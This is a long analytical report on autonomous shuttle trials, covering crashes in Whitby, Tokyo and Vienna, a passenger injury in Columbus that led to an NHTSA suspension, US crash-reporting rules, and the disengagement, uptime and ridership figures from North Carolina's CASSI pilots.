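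The shuttle was in manual mode before and during the crash, so police concluded that its "hazard mitigation safety systems", which worked in automated mode, were disabled. Durham Region Transit (2022), the local transit agency, confirmed that the shuttle was out of service at the time and expected the attendant to recover fully. The Whitby trial ended in February 2022, and nearby Toronto cancelled its own Olli trial.

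A regional spokesperson said that the collision avoidance technology had not failed, which is narrowly correct because the technology was off. AutoGuardian, the company that led the project and trained the attendants, blamed the attendant. Its chief executive, Tenille Houston, called the crash "operator error not following the training precisely as intended", as Yakub (2022) reported in *What autonomous shuttle setbacks in Whitby and Toronto tell us about safety*. Houston added that applicants needed at least five years' driving experience and a clean record. AutoGuardian was not a neutral judge of its own training. The police statements do not give the shuttle's speed or explain why it went out of control.

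Another investigation might have settled this. Police told CTV News that they were working in parallel with Ontario's Ministry of Labour, which handles workplace safety (*1 person taken to hospital after collision in Whitby*). The ministry does not appear to have published any charge or finding.

The cause of the crash is unknown, so nobody can say whether the automated protections would have kept the shuttle on the road. But the crash reveals a weakness in the safety arrangements. Attendants drive manually when the automation cannot handle a situation and when they move the shuttle outside service hours, and if manual mode switches off the protections, they lose them at those times.

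One plausible reason for this design is that a shuttle that stops 3 metres short of every obstacle can't get past a parked van unless the attendant can override that rule. But the override doesn't have to turn everything off. Many ordinary cars brake automatically for obstacles while a person is driving, and they let the driver get much closer than 3 metres first.

A minor collision in central Tokyo, described in a case summary from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, shows a subtler version of the same problem. It involved a Navya Arma that the company now called BOLDLY was preparing for a trial in March 2020. The shuttle was pulling in towards a stop when it detected a parked vehicle and began to slow. Its detection then briefly became unstable, and it sped up. The attendant applied a weak manual brake. The shuttle immediately detected the vehicle again and commanded strong braking, but the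 attendant's weak brake cancelled the command. About half a second later the attendant switched to the strong manual brake, too late to avoid contact.

Navya analysed the logs, ran simulations and tested the vehicle. It found no fault in the shuttle and concluded that it would have stopped in time if the attendant had not intervened or had pressed the emergency stop at once. BOLDLY therefore named two causes, the attendant's inappropriate intervention and the unstable detection that prompted it. This seems harsh on the attendant, who braked after seeing the shuttle accelerate towards a parked vehicle. The design was also a problem, because the attendant's gentler braking command overrode the shuttle's stronger one. A system that always applied the harder of the two would have avoided this.

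The problem persists. MLIT's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a collection of accident examples for people planning Japanese trials, describes two cases of property damage caused by mistakes in switching between automated and manual driving. One driver was looking away, and the other trusted the system too much.

### Tokyo: a person's judgement in place of the system's

Toyota's e-Palette shuttles, which are battery-powered and hold 14 people including the operator, carried athletes around the Olympic and Paralympic village in Tokyo in 2021. On 26 August, one of the shuttles hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, at a pedestrian crossing. Kitazono had cuts and bruises and missed an event, according to the BBC's *Tokyo 2020*.

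Toyota (2021) published its account four days later. The shuttle was turning right at a junction without traffic lights when it detected a person and stopped. The operator, as Toyota called the attendant, judged that it was safe to continue and restarted the shuttle. The operator then began to slow it manually, the shuttle detected a pedestrian and braked automatically, and the operator also applied the emergency brake. The shuttle hit Kitazono before it had stopped completely.

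Two years later, Japan's official committee for investigating automated vehicle accidents (自動運転車事故調査委員会) corrected and extended this account in its *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023). It found that just before the shuttle came to a full stop, the operator had restarted it by pressing a "GO" button on a touchscreen, which made it accelerate to a preset speed. The operator could slow or stop the shuttle, but in this mode had no accelerator or steering.

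Pressing "GO" also changed what the shuttle would brake for. When approaching a crossing, it normally stopped for anyone on its part of the crossing or on the adjacent pavement. After a restart, it still checked the crossing but ignored the pavement, on the assumption that the operator had checked it. Kitazono turned from the pavement towards the crossing about four seconds before the shuttle finally stopped. The operator pressed "SLOW DOWN" just before Kitazono stepped into the road, which the committee judged too late.

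The operator overrode a cautious stop, and the design then removed part of the protection that had made the shuttle stop. Toyota intended the shuttle to work this way. Once it had stopped for someone at a crossing, only a person could restart it. Similarly, attendants in North Carolina had to approve every unprotected left turn. This arrangement is safe only if the person looks at least as carefully as the system would have.

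These operators already had far more training than those in Linköping, so more training may not be enough to fix the problem. Toyota gave them about 33 hours of practical instruction at its own site, 98 hours of online classes, and further practice in the village over the two months before the Games. They rehearsed near misses in a simulator and learned to keep a hand next to the emergency stop button.

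The committee put only part of the blame on the operator. Toyota had asked for traffic lights at the junction, but the organisers used guides instead, and the parties never properly agreed how many they needed. Pedestrians had priority at the crossing, yet the security company had taught its guides to hold back pedestrians instead of vehicles. The guide at this crossing gestured but did not call out, and Kitazono may not have been able to see the gestures. The committee's chapter on causes also covers the shuttle's detection and braking.

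Police took a narrower view than the committee, partly because they look for an offence, while the committee was trying to prevent the next accident. In January 2022, police referred the 39-year-old operator to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving causing injury, having found nothing wrong with the vehicle, according to Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022). The operator admitted the allegation.

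Who was responsible depends partly on the shuttle's level of automation. Before the Games, Toyota described the e-Palette as a Level 4 vehicle with a safety operator on board. The committee found that the shuttle ran at Level 2, where the human has to watch the road the whole time. It recommended that vehicles not give the person driving the false impression that the system is responsible, and that everyone involved in a service know the actual level.

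When the service resumed on 31 August, operators controlled speed and stopping by hand, and each shuttle carried two safety staff instead of one, as Insurance Journal reported in *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021). The organisers also increased the number of guides at junctions from 6 to more than 20. Although an operator had made a mistake, giving operators more control could still help because they could approach a crossing slowly while checking it. With "GO", they could only wait or accelerate to a preset speed.

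The emergency stop also cut all power to the shuttle before it could save the detailed sensor data from the crash. Basic data on speed and braking survived, but investigators lost the record of exactly what the sensors had detected.

### Harm that attendants prevented

Accident reports are a biased sample of what attendants do. An attendant's failure often leads to a crash that is investigated, but usually nobody writes a report when an attendant brakes in time. These cases therefore don't show that shuttles would be safer without attendants.

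Accounts from inside the trials describe many such interventions. In the pilot that Zhong and colleagues studied, attendants learned where the shuttle tended to go wrong and took over before it did. The shuttle could not interpret the movement of cross traffic, so the attendants decided when it should pull away at junctions. The pilot carried about 1,500 passengers without what the researchers call a real accident. In Oxfordshire, the drivers also learned where the minibus would brake hard or swerve and took over first, though they told Flower and colleagues that they did this mostly for comfort and punctuality.

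Occasionally the records do include an attendant's success, because it was only partial. In November 2021, engineers in Ito, a coastal city south-west of Tokyo, were testing a remotely driven vehicle. On a downhill stretch the video link deteriorated, and the remote driver pressed the brake without effect. A safety attendant in the front passenger seat noticed and braked, slowing the vehicle just before its left mirror touched a pedestrian, who was unhurt. Shizuoka Prefecture's official account, *歩行者との接触事案の原因究明及び再発防止対策について*, classes the incident as a contact with a pedestrian, although it would probably have been worse without the attendant.

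It is much harder to say how often attendants prevent harm. Operators in the Tokyo village pressed the emergency stop 42 times while the village was open for the Olympics, slightly more than once a day across a fleet of up to 11 shuttles. Some of those stops may have prevented an injury, and others may have been needless or even risky for standing passengers, but the count alone doesn't show which were which. Zhong and colleagues had less information, because the manufacturer refused to release its operating data and they had to rely on the attendants' observations.

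When Navya investigated the collision in central Tokyo, it replayed the event from its logs to estimate what the shuttle would have done if the attendant had not intervened. Operators could do the same for interventions that ended well. They would need to save the data from every intervention, including emergency stops, and their estimates would depend on how realistically the simulation represented other people's movements. The simulation's realism therefore matters when using trials with an attendant to infer how safe a shuttle would be without one.

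## Sudden stops, suspensions and return to service

The hard braking that attendants tried to prevent was usually deliberate. Shuttle makers programmed their vehicles to stop when something seemed wrong on the road or in the vehicle. EasyMile's shuttles have what the company calls a safety chain, a set of rules that must be met for the shuttle to keep driving. *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024), an account by Smart Columbus, the Ohio city's transport programme, explains that weight distribution and the state of the road can affect whether the rules are met. The shuttle may also stop for another vehicle's exhaust if its sensors register the exhaust as an object.

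### Why stopping is the default

A faulty shuttle needs fewer working functions to stop than to do anything else. To pull over or continue slowly to the next stop, it must be able to locate itself, detect what is around it and steer, and the fault may have disabled one of these functions. Braking needs none of them and can work even in a power failure. A shuttle that cannot steer around obstacles also has few other options.

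This policy is workable because a slow shuttle can stop within a metre or two. "We operate at such low speeds precisely for this reason," EasyMile said in a release quoted in Government Fleet's *NHTSA Suspends Columbus Autonomous Vehicle Pilot* (2020).

A stop from low speed can still be harsh, because the force on a passenger depends on how quickly the speed changes. If a shuttle travelling at 7.1 mph (3.17 metres per second) slows at a constant rate, its deceleration is its initial speed divided by the stopping time, and its stopping distance is half its initial speed multiplied by that time.

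| Assumed stopping time | Deceleration | As a share of gravity | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.3 m/s² | 0.65 g | 0.8 m |
| 1 second | 3.2 m/s² | 0.32 g | 1.6 m |
| 2 seconds | 1.6 m/s² | 0.16 g | 3.2 m |

In the half-second stop, a passenger weighing 70 kg needs a horizontal force of about 440 newtons, nearly two-thirds of their weight, to slow down with the shuttle. Without a seat belt, that force has to come from friction with the seat, from the feet or from a hand on a rail. If these are not enough, the passenger keeps moving forward while the seat stops. Stopping over two seconds instead would cut the force by three-quarters, but the shuttle would travel another 2.4 metres and could hit someone standing in front of it.

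Equipment that detects hard braking in ordinary vehicles may miss such a stop. According to the NTSB, Keolis had installed a camera in the Las Vegas shuttle that saved a recording after certain events, including a loss of 9 mph in one second. That is a deceleration of about 0.41 g, and the half-second stop is more than 50% harder. But if the device compares speeds a full second apart, a stop from 7.1 mph cannot trigger a recording, because the shuttle loses only 7.1 mph.

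A stop can also leave the shuttle in someone's way, as in Las Vegas, where the truck hit a stationary shuttle. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that officials in Columbus told drivers to keep their distance because an unplanned stop could lead to a rear-end collision. The risk grows when nobody is on board to move the vehicle. NHTSA has documented driverless vehicles that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. A full stop therefore counts as a minimal risk condition only if the shuttle stops somewhere reasonably safe, and its software did not choose where to stop.

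### The fall in Columbus

Smart Columbus began its Linden LEAP service in early February 2020. Two EasyMile EZ10s offered free rides on a three-mile, four-stop route in Linden, a residential neighbourhood, between a transit centre and a community house that supplied food. The programme had run 115 tests and planning exercises, and a local company, EmpowerBus, had hired ten attendants, seven of whom lived in Linden or came from there. The shuttles had carried about 50 riders when the service stopped, according to WOSU's *Federal Regulators Suspend Driverless Shuttles Across Country After Columbus Incident*.

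On 20 February, one of the shuttles pulled away from a recreation centre with an attendant and two passengers on board, then stopped suddenly from 7.1 mph. In the onboard video, as described in *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (Duncan, 2020), the three are chatting about how the shuttle works when the stop throws the attendant across the cabin and a 44-year-old passenger out of her seat. Medics took the passenger to hospital with minor injuries. Smart Columbus wrote that she had "slipped from her seat to the floor", which sounds gentler than what the video shows.

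The attendant then started the shuttle again to get it out of the road, and one passenger objected loudly. The attendant had only bad options, either leaving the shuttle stopped in the street or moving it with an injured person inside after it had just braked for no visible reason.

EasyMile's review found that the brakes had responded to a slight deviation in the steering. Smart Columbus compares this to a steering wheel slipping in a driver's hands. The deviation was outside the safety chain's limits, so the shuttle made an emergency stop.

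In *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension*, EasyMile calls the stop "the safest response" and says that subways and trams sometimes brake suddenly too, and more abruptly, but it gives no braking figures for the shuttle, subways or trams. There is a reasonable case for stopping at once when the steering doesn't follow its commands, since the shuttle may be about to leave its path. But a small deviation could be harmless, and then the stop itself is the main danger. Software that brakes fully in both cases will sometimes injure people unnecessarily.

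EasyMile says it later "modified the command that led to the stop", and Smart Columbus reports that the new rules were meant to reduce sudden stops while staying within established safety limits. This suggests that EasyMile thought the previous rules were stricter than necessary. Neither account gives the size of the steering deviation or the new tolerance.

### The suspension and the return plan

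Smart Columbus halted both Linden shuttles, and EasyMile staff arrived on 24 February to examine them. The next day NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. NHTSA wrote to the shuttles' operators that continuing to carry passengers "may present an unacceptable safety risk".

The suspension applied only to carrying passengers, so the shuttles could still drive empty on public roads. *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that EasyMile took the regulator's decision to allow this as "a clear indication it considers them safe for other road users". That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a shuttle that stops without warning is also a hazard for the driver behind. Two of the 16 shuttles were in Virginia projects that were not carrying passengers, so the order changed little there.

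Because the projects shared a manufacturer, a fall in one neighbourhood stopped passenger rides in cities from Utah to New Jersey, though each city had only one or a few shuttles. Gainesville, Florida, had opened its service earlier the same month.

Jason Levine, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer advocacy group, thought the halt might have been the right decision but criticised how NHTSA had announced it. The announcement came on the day of an NTSB hearing that faulted NHTSA's oversight of Tesla's partially automated cars. Levine said this "smacks of a PR stunt".

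NHTSA acted only five days after the fall, so the timing proves little about its motives. But Levine's comparison reflects a real imbalance in the agency's powers. The shuttles needed federal permission to be on the road, so NHTSA could stop them with a letter. US carmakers certify their own cars and can sell them without NHTSA's prior approval, and to get those cars fixed the agency generally has to establish a defect and seek a recall. NHTSA could therefore act faster against 16 slow shuttles, each with an attendant, than against a much larger number of fast cars.

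In May 2020 NHTSA approved EasyMile's plan for returning to service. Smart Columbus and the ten other US organisations running EasyMile shuttles had contributed to it. NHTSA judged that six corrective actions were enough to reduce the risk from a sudden stop, Transport Topics' *NHTSA Lets Self-Driving Shuttle Resume Carrying People* reports. Smart Columbus lists the six:

- an audio message warning that the shuttle can stop suddenly
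- more signs
- more safety training for attendants
- an alternative hand-held controller for manual driving
- a way to measure attendants' performance
- seat belts on every shuttle

EasyMile also had to update the software, and operators had to stop passengers from standing, which roughly halved the usual capacity. NHTSA let local operators decide how to manage the use of the seat belts.

Of these measures, only the software update dealt with what had triggered the brakes. The others were meant to make sudden stops less harmful or to help the attendant. In a statement that May, Smart Columbus (2020) said the adjustments would "reduce – but not entirely prevent – sudden stops", so it was sensible to prepare for them too.

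Smart Columbus also convened an independent panel of operational, technical and project management experts, which focused on what happens after a stop. On the panel's advice, the programme decided that attendants should generally not move a shuttle after an incident unless a supervisor or the police told them to, and then only in manual mode. It also added practice with simulated incidents, more vehicle testing and an orange warning triangle for the attendant to place on the road behind a stopped shuttle.

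After federal approval, NHTSA still had to review a plan from each importer and accept a request for reinstatement before service could restart. By then the pandemic had closed many services, and EmpowerBus had gone out of business, so Columbus needed a new company to supply attendants. The Linden shuttles did not carry passengers again. In July 2020 they returned to the road to deliver boxes of food from the community house, and that service ended in 2021. The food did not need seat belts or protection from sudden stops, so the deliveries gave no evidence on whether the new measures protected passengers.

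### Babcock Ranch and Vienna

NHTSA's 2018 order against the school shuttle at Babcock Ranch, Florida, did not concern how the vehicle drove, and no crash or injury had prompted it. Transdev, the operator, replied that the shuttle had run on only five Fridays, with at most five pupils, on a three-block trip over private roads. Its top speed was 8 mph, a safety monitor was always on board, and the families had consented. Parents and children had already been riding the same shuttle at weekends.

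These facts suggest that the physical risk was small, but NHTSA's complaint was about the undisclosed school use. The order upheld the requirement to get NHTSA's permission. If an operator could add a new group of passengers because it considered the risk low, NHTSA would no longer control the stages of the trial.

This halt provided little information about the shuttle, and Transdev did not have to fix anything on it. Transdev said it had chosen to end the planned six-week pilot one week early "out of deference to NHTSA". To run the school service again, it would have needed approval for that use.

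In Vienna, the operator itself stopped the trial after a collision. Wiener Linien, the city's public transport company, had been testing two Navya shuttles in the Seestadt district since 6 June 2019, each with a professional driver on board. On 18 July, one struck a 30-year-old pedestrian in the knee at 12 km/h, causing minor injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Bus Hits Pedestrian in Vienna, Halting Trials* (2019).

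Wiener Linien quickly suggested that the pedestrian was at fault, telling The Register (2019) that witnesses had said she was wearing headphones. Headphones might explain why she did not notice the shuttle, but not why a vehicle designed to stop for obstacles hit her.

The shuttle might not have had time to stop. At 12 km/h, a shuttle braking at 0.65 g needs about 0.9 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take hold. If a person steps out closer than that, the shuttle will hit them even if everything works. If the pedestrian had been in its path for longer, the detection or the braking must have failed. The shuttle's logs could help distinguish these explanations, and a spokesperson said the company was already analysing them. MediaPost's *Driverless Bus, Pedestrian Collision Halts Vienna Trials* (2019) reported that the shuttles would stay in the garage until the matter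 was clear. They were taking passengers again by November.

Wiener Linien had named a condition for restarting, which was an explanation of the collision. Transdev named no condition in its statement on Babcock Ranch. Requiring an explanation is weaker than requiring a fix, because an operator can understand a collision completely and still be unable to prevent the next one.

### What operators have to report

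A regulator can only order a halt if it hears about the problem. In Las Vegas, Keolis had 24 hours to report crashes, near misses and situations that required a change to the system. Reports of the last two kinds can reveal a weakness before it injures anyone, but they depend on the operator to recognise a near miss and be willing to call it one.

NHTSA's general crash-reporting order covers more companies but requires them to report less. NHTSA first issued it in 2021 to named manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles and of cars with Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It names EasyMile, Navya and the shuttle operator Beep, among others.

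The reporting rules cover crashes on publicly accessible roads in which an automated vehicle's driving system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed or if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something.

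NHTSA's crash-reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property. On a plain reading, this excludes a passenger's fall inside a shuttle that hits nothing, even if the passenger goes to hospital, so the incident that led NHTSA to suspend 16 shuttles would not need a report.

The difference becomes clearer if both sets of rules are applied to the kinds of incident that shuttles have had.

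| Incident | Terms of the Las Vegas permission | Crash-reporting order in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shuttle in automated mode hits a pedestrian | Report within 24 hours | Report within five days |
| A truck hits a stopped shuttle, and nobody is hurt | Report within 24 hours | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |
| A passenger falls in a sudden stop | Probably reportable, if the maker has to modify the system | No report |
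| A shuttle crashes after more than 30 seconds in manual mode | Report within 24 hours | No report |
| A near miss | Report within 24 hours | No report |

The Whitby shuttle crashed in Canada, outside NHTSA's jurisdiction, but a similar crash in the United States could fall under the fourth row. The 30-second limit makes sense for finding defects in automated driving. It is less useful for judging a shuttle service, because attendants drive manually as part of their normal work.

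The order does close one loophole. Fewer crashes have to be reported for Level 2 systems, and people disagreed about which level the shuttles had reached. NHTSA therefore treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one. A maker that advertises a future Level 4 shuttle must follow the stricter rules even if the attendant still does much of the work.

The published crash counts can't be used to calculate a crash rate because, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential two of the most useful entries on the form for a staged trial: the written description of the crash and whether the vehicle was within its operating domain.

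NHTSA can still investigate incidents that are not crashes, and the public can report safety problems to it directly. The 2025 order runs for three years from its date of issue, and in 2026 the agency sought comments on extending and modifying the reporting requirements. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing and advocacy organisation, responded. A rule requiring automated passenger services to report falls that send someone to hospital would cover the Columbus case without making operators record every harsh stop.

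### What made a pause informative

A pause in service prevents harm while it lasts, but the next stage will be safer only if someone finds the cause, changes something and checks that the change works. The three halts differed widely in how much of this work followed.

| Halt | Cause | Change | Condition for restarting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babcock Ranch, 2018 | Use outside the federal permission | End of the school trips | Federal approval for that use |
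| Vienna, 2019 | Under investigation when the trial stopped | None announced in the first days | An explanation from the logs |
| Columbus, 2020 | Steering deviation outside the safety rules | New braking command, seat belts, warnings and training | Completed measures and NHTSA's acceptance |

The Columbus incident was the most fully explained, but its cause was still only partly known. In their statements, EasyMile and Smart Columbus identified the steering deviation that triggered the brakes but did not explain what caused it. The conditions for restarting were also incomplete. NHTSA could check that a shuttle had seat belts and that its operator had a training plan, but the published conditions did not include a maximum rate of sudden stops or a limit on how hard the shuttle could brake.

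The suspension was a good time for such a test because the shuttles could still drive without passengers, and EasyMile said at the time that it was running test loops. NHTSA could have asked the company to drive a set distance with the old software and the new, at different loads, and count the sudden stops. The count would have shown whether the update reduced sudden stops, but an update can do that by making the shuttle too tolerant of real faults. Testers would also have needed to introduce steering errors on purpose and confirm that the shuttle still stopped for the dangerous ones.

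Any such analysis depends on good records. The Las Vegas shuttle's two computers could store at least 12 hours of driving data, sensor readings and video. Keolis's camera, which helped the NTSB check Navya's account, saved footage only because the attendant struck the window. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) asks whether an applicant's vehicle saves enough data to find the root cause of incidents as well as collisions. A regulator that asked this before passenger service began would be better able to set conditions for a restart.

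An earlier fall in Utah shows that a similar injury can happen again without a wider review. In July 2019, seven months before the Columbus incident, an EasyMile shuttle there stopped abruptly and injured a 76-year-old passenger. Shepardson reports that EasyMile told a local newspaper the shuttle had responded to an obstacle "as it is programmed to do". The shuttle's maximum speed was lowered, and the company added signs warning of sudden stops. In Columbus, according to the city's spokesperson, signs and attendants also reminded passengers to hold on. These warnings did not prevent the second injury, and NHTSA's return plan called for more of them. The seat belts were the more important addition because they could protect passengers whether the shuttle braked for an obstacle, a steering deviation or a cause nobody had yet identified.

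## What the trials measured: speed, disengagements, uptime and ridership

Falls and collisions were rare, so sponsors judged their shuttles mainly by routine figures such as speed, disengagements, uptime and ridership. Each leaves something out, so any of them can look good even when the service is poor.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed | How fast the shuttle moves along its route | The wait for it, and any detour |
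| Time in automated mode | Share of time on the route when the software is driving | Help from the attendant that does not end automated mode |
| Disengagements | Changes from automated to manual driving | How serious each one was |
| Uptime | Hours run divided by hours scheduled | When the lost hours fell |
| Ridership | Number of passengers | Why they rode, and how they would have travelled otherwise |

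The North Carolina Department of Transportation (NCDOT) published these figures for most of its pilots. Its programme, Connected Autonomous Shuttle Supporting Innovation (CASSI), ran four pilots between 2020 and 2023, each with one free shuttle. Beep operated the last two and sent NCDOT weekly reports. According to NCDOT's *CASSI at UNC Charlotte* (2024), attendants recorded passengers and disengagements by hand, and other data came from the shuttle's computer. NCDOT checked each report for errors, but the attendants were supposed to watch the road while also keeping these records.

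### The North Carolina results

Searcy and Good bring the four pilots together in their January 2025 review.

| | N.C. State University | Wright Brothers Memorial | Bond Park, Cary | UNC Charlotte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 7–25 Feb 2020 | 20 Apr–16 July 2021 | 6 Mar–2 June 2023 | 12 July–21 Dec 2023 |
| Shuttle | EasyMile EZ10 | EasyMile EZ10 | Navya Autonom | Navya Autonom |
| Route | 0.8 miles | 1.5 miles | 1.6 miles | 2.2 miles |
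| Average speed | Not available | 5.2 mph | 5.4 mph | 6.2 mph |
| Time in automated mode | Not available | 87.0% | 98.3% | 91.0% |
| Disengagements | Not available | 620 (11.5 a day) | 179 (2.9 a day) | 267 (2.4 a day) |
| Uptime | 52.0% | 72.7% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Trips | Not available | 809 | 494 | 825 |
| Passengers | Not available | 3,380 | 1,718 | 565 |

The 52% uptime for N.C. State looks like a mistake. It comes from dividing 79 hours of service by 152 scheduled hours, or 19 eight-hour days. But the service ran from Monday to Friday, and only 13 of those 19 days were weekdays. Thirteen eight-hour days would be 104 scheduled hours, for an uptime of 76%.

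Disengagements fell from 11.5 a day in the Wright Brothers pilot to 2.4 in the Cary pilot, but the vehicle, the operator and the site all changed between the two, so the fall is not good evidence of progress.

Cary and Charlotte make a better comparison because Beep used the same shuttle in both, and NCDOT made the second pilot harder on purpose. The Cary route, in Bond Park, had one temporary traffic light and a 15 mph speed limit. The Charlotte route had four permanent signals, on a campus full of buses, cyclists, scooters and delivery robots. The share of time in manual mode rose from 1.7% in Cary to 9.0% in Charlotte. NCDOT concluded that the campus was beyond the shuttle's capabilities and returned the shuttle to Beep.

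In one sense, staged deployment worked as intended here, since the harder stage exposed a limit before anyone bought a fleet. But there had already been signs of the problem in Cary, the easier stage, where the traffic light was also the most common cause of disengagement. NCDOT's *CASSI in Cary’s Bond Park* (2023) acknowledges that more testing of the radio link before launch would have helped.

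Searcy and Good conclude that the technology "is not mature and is not ready to be mainstreamed or scaled". They also summarise eight other US projects from 2018 to 2023, mostly in words, so the results are hard to compare. The Orlando project lost nearly a third of its scheduled hours. The University of Michigan found that its shuttles were too slow and had too few stops to be practical for daily travel. In New Jersey, a Navya shuttle on a closed course performed within its maker's specifications but was evidently not ready for the next stage, because it could not run consistently without an attendant's supervision.

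### What a disengagement count contains

Beep's attendants gave a cause for each disengagement.

| Recorded cause | Bond Park, Cary | UNC Charlotte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights | 28% | 45% |
| Other road users | 13% | 18% |
| Loss of positioning signal | 20% | 8% |
| Blocked stop | 15% | 7% |
| Fault or error code | 12% | 3% |
| Everything else, including vegetation | 12% | 19% |

Most of these disengagements were nuisances. For example, the shuttle sometimes stopped at a green light when communication with the traffic lights failed. The category "other road users" often meant a vehicle parked in or too close to the shuttle's path. A few disengagements may have prevented crashes, but the totals combine them with routine drives around parked cars.

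The disengagement count also left out many of the interventions that mattered most for safety. Beep trained its attendants not to switch to manual driving near pedestrians, cyclists or scooter riders unless they had to, and to press a "STOP" button on the touchscreen instead. This was probably good practice, since manual driving with a hand-held controller is awkward, but Beep did not count these stops as disengagements.

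Attendants can also reduce the number of disengagements in ways that inconvenience passengers. Searcy and Good report that the attendant in Orlando regularly halted the shuttle 30 feet (9 metres) from the designated stops, because a disengagement at a stop would require a full system reset.

Dividing the time in manual mode by the number of disengagements gives a rough check on the count. The UNC Charlotte shuttle was in manual mode for 9% of its 625 hours of service, or about 56 hours, which is nearly 13 minutes for each recorded disengagement. The same calculation gives about two minutes in Cary and three and a half at the Wright Brothers Memorial. Charlotte had the fewest disengagements per day but by far the most manual driving for each one.

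The problems there may have taken longer to fix, since attendants sometimes had to restart equipment after a failure at the lights, or the attendants may not have logged every disengagement. The published dataset, NCDOT's *CASSI at UNC Charlotte Disengagement*, combines Beep's reports on disengagements with its reports on the roadside radios. NCDOT found inconsistencies between the two sets of reports, and Beep acknowledged that some records were incomplete or missing.

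### How much disengagements slowed the shuttle

In *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025) studied the Charlotte shuttle from July to December 2023. An onboard tablet logged the shuttle's position only when it stopped. The researchers used these records to calculate travel times between stops, then matched each run by time with Beep's disengagement log and hourly weather data. They kept only the 244 disengagements within 50 feet of the route.

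They then fitted a regression model to the speeds on seven segments of the route. The model estimates the average effect of a disengagement and lets that effect differ between segments. It also adjusts for crossings, junctions, weather, time of day and any extra stops.

A disengagement lowered the shuttle's expected speed on that segment by about 55%, so a stretch that normally took three minutes would take nearly seven. The estimated change in the logarithm of expected speed was −0.803 (e^−0.803 ≈ 0.45), with a standard error of 0.246. This implies a 95% range of roughly 27% to 72% slower, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

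The model may understate the delay from a disengagement because it counts extra stops separately. One extra stop slows a segment by about 33%, and if a disengagement also makes the shuttle stop, the combined slowdown is about 70%. But some of the slowdown may come from the traffic that caused the disengagement, and position data recorded only at stops cannot separate that from the effect of the disengagement itself.

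The differences between segments are less certain. Grandhi and colleagues found a correlation of exactly −1 between a segment's usual speed and the effect of a disengagement there, and concluded that disengagements had a worse effect on faster segments. With only seven segments, this correlation more likely means the model had too little data to estimate usual speed and the disengagement effect separately.

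Disengagements still do not explain why the service was so slow. If all 825 trips had covered all seven segments, a disengagement would have occurred on only about 4% of the runs between stops. Even if each of those runs took more than three times as long as normal, removing every disengagement would have saved less than 10% of the running time. The true share of runs with a disengagement is a little higher because some trips skipped part of the route, but most of the time the shuttle was slow while its software was working as intended.

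### Uptime and the hours passengers lost

The shuttles in Cary and Charlotte ran for about 85% of their scheduled hours, but the lost hours were spread over many days. UNC Charlotte had full service on only 56 of 114 scheduled days, and Cary on 28 of 64. The Wright Brothers shuttle had lower uptime but ran full service on 46 of 64 days, because most of its lost hours came from ten days when it did not run at all. Regular passengers might well prefer the Wright Brothers pattern, since they can plan around a shuttle that is out all day but not around one that stops running partway through the day.

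An average over several months also hides the bad weeks. In its third week, the Charlotte shuttle ran for 38% of its scheduled hours, mainly because it lost its satellite positioning signal. To fix this, the attendant had to park the shuttle, walk to an academic building, get onto the roof and restart the antenna's equipment with a borrowed monitor and mouse. Beep later added evening services to make up for lost hours, but rides added in November could not help anyone who had needed the shuttle to get to class in July.

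Uptime can overstate how much of the day a shuttle was available, because it does not count planned breaks as lost time. UNC Charlotte's shuttle stopped for two hours at midday to charge. Counting those hours as lost time would lower its uptime from 85% to about 65%. Passengers had no shuttle at lunchtime, although planning the break was sensible and they knew about it in advance.

### Why people rode

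Rider surveys suggest that the Cary and Charlotte shuttles were about equally useful for transport, although Cary's carried 28 passengers a day and Charlotte's carried five. In Cary, 79% of respondents had come to the park to ride the shuttle, and only 9% were using it to reach a particular destination, including those who also rode for fun. In Charlotte, 59% had a destination. If the respondents were typical, each shuttle carried about three people a day who were trying to get somewhere.

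This is a rough estimate, because the online survey had only 145 respondents in Cary and 59 in Charlotte, all self-selected. It still shows that ridership on a free novelty service reveals little about demand for transport. Asking passengers what they would have done without the shuttle is a better test. In Charlotte, 44% would have taken a bus or other transit, 39% would have walked and 7% would not have made the trip. In Cary, which had no other transit inside the park, 41% would have gone by car and 19% would not have made the trip. The Cary shuttle created some new trips, but many riders made the trip in order to ride the shuttle.

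Tourist sites attract even more curious riders. The National Park Service ran two pilots in 2021 to test the technology and assess its costs and benefits, including visitor satisfaction (*NPS Emerging Mobility*, 2022). One was the Wright Brothers shuttle, and the other was in Yellowstone, where Beep operated two Olli shuttles from June to August (Cregger, 2022). Together the two pilots carried more than 13,400 riders on over 3,300 trips. Subtracting the Wright Brothers figures leaves about 10,000 riders and 2,500 trips for Yellowstone.

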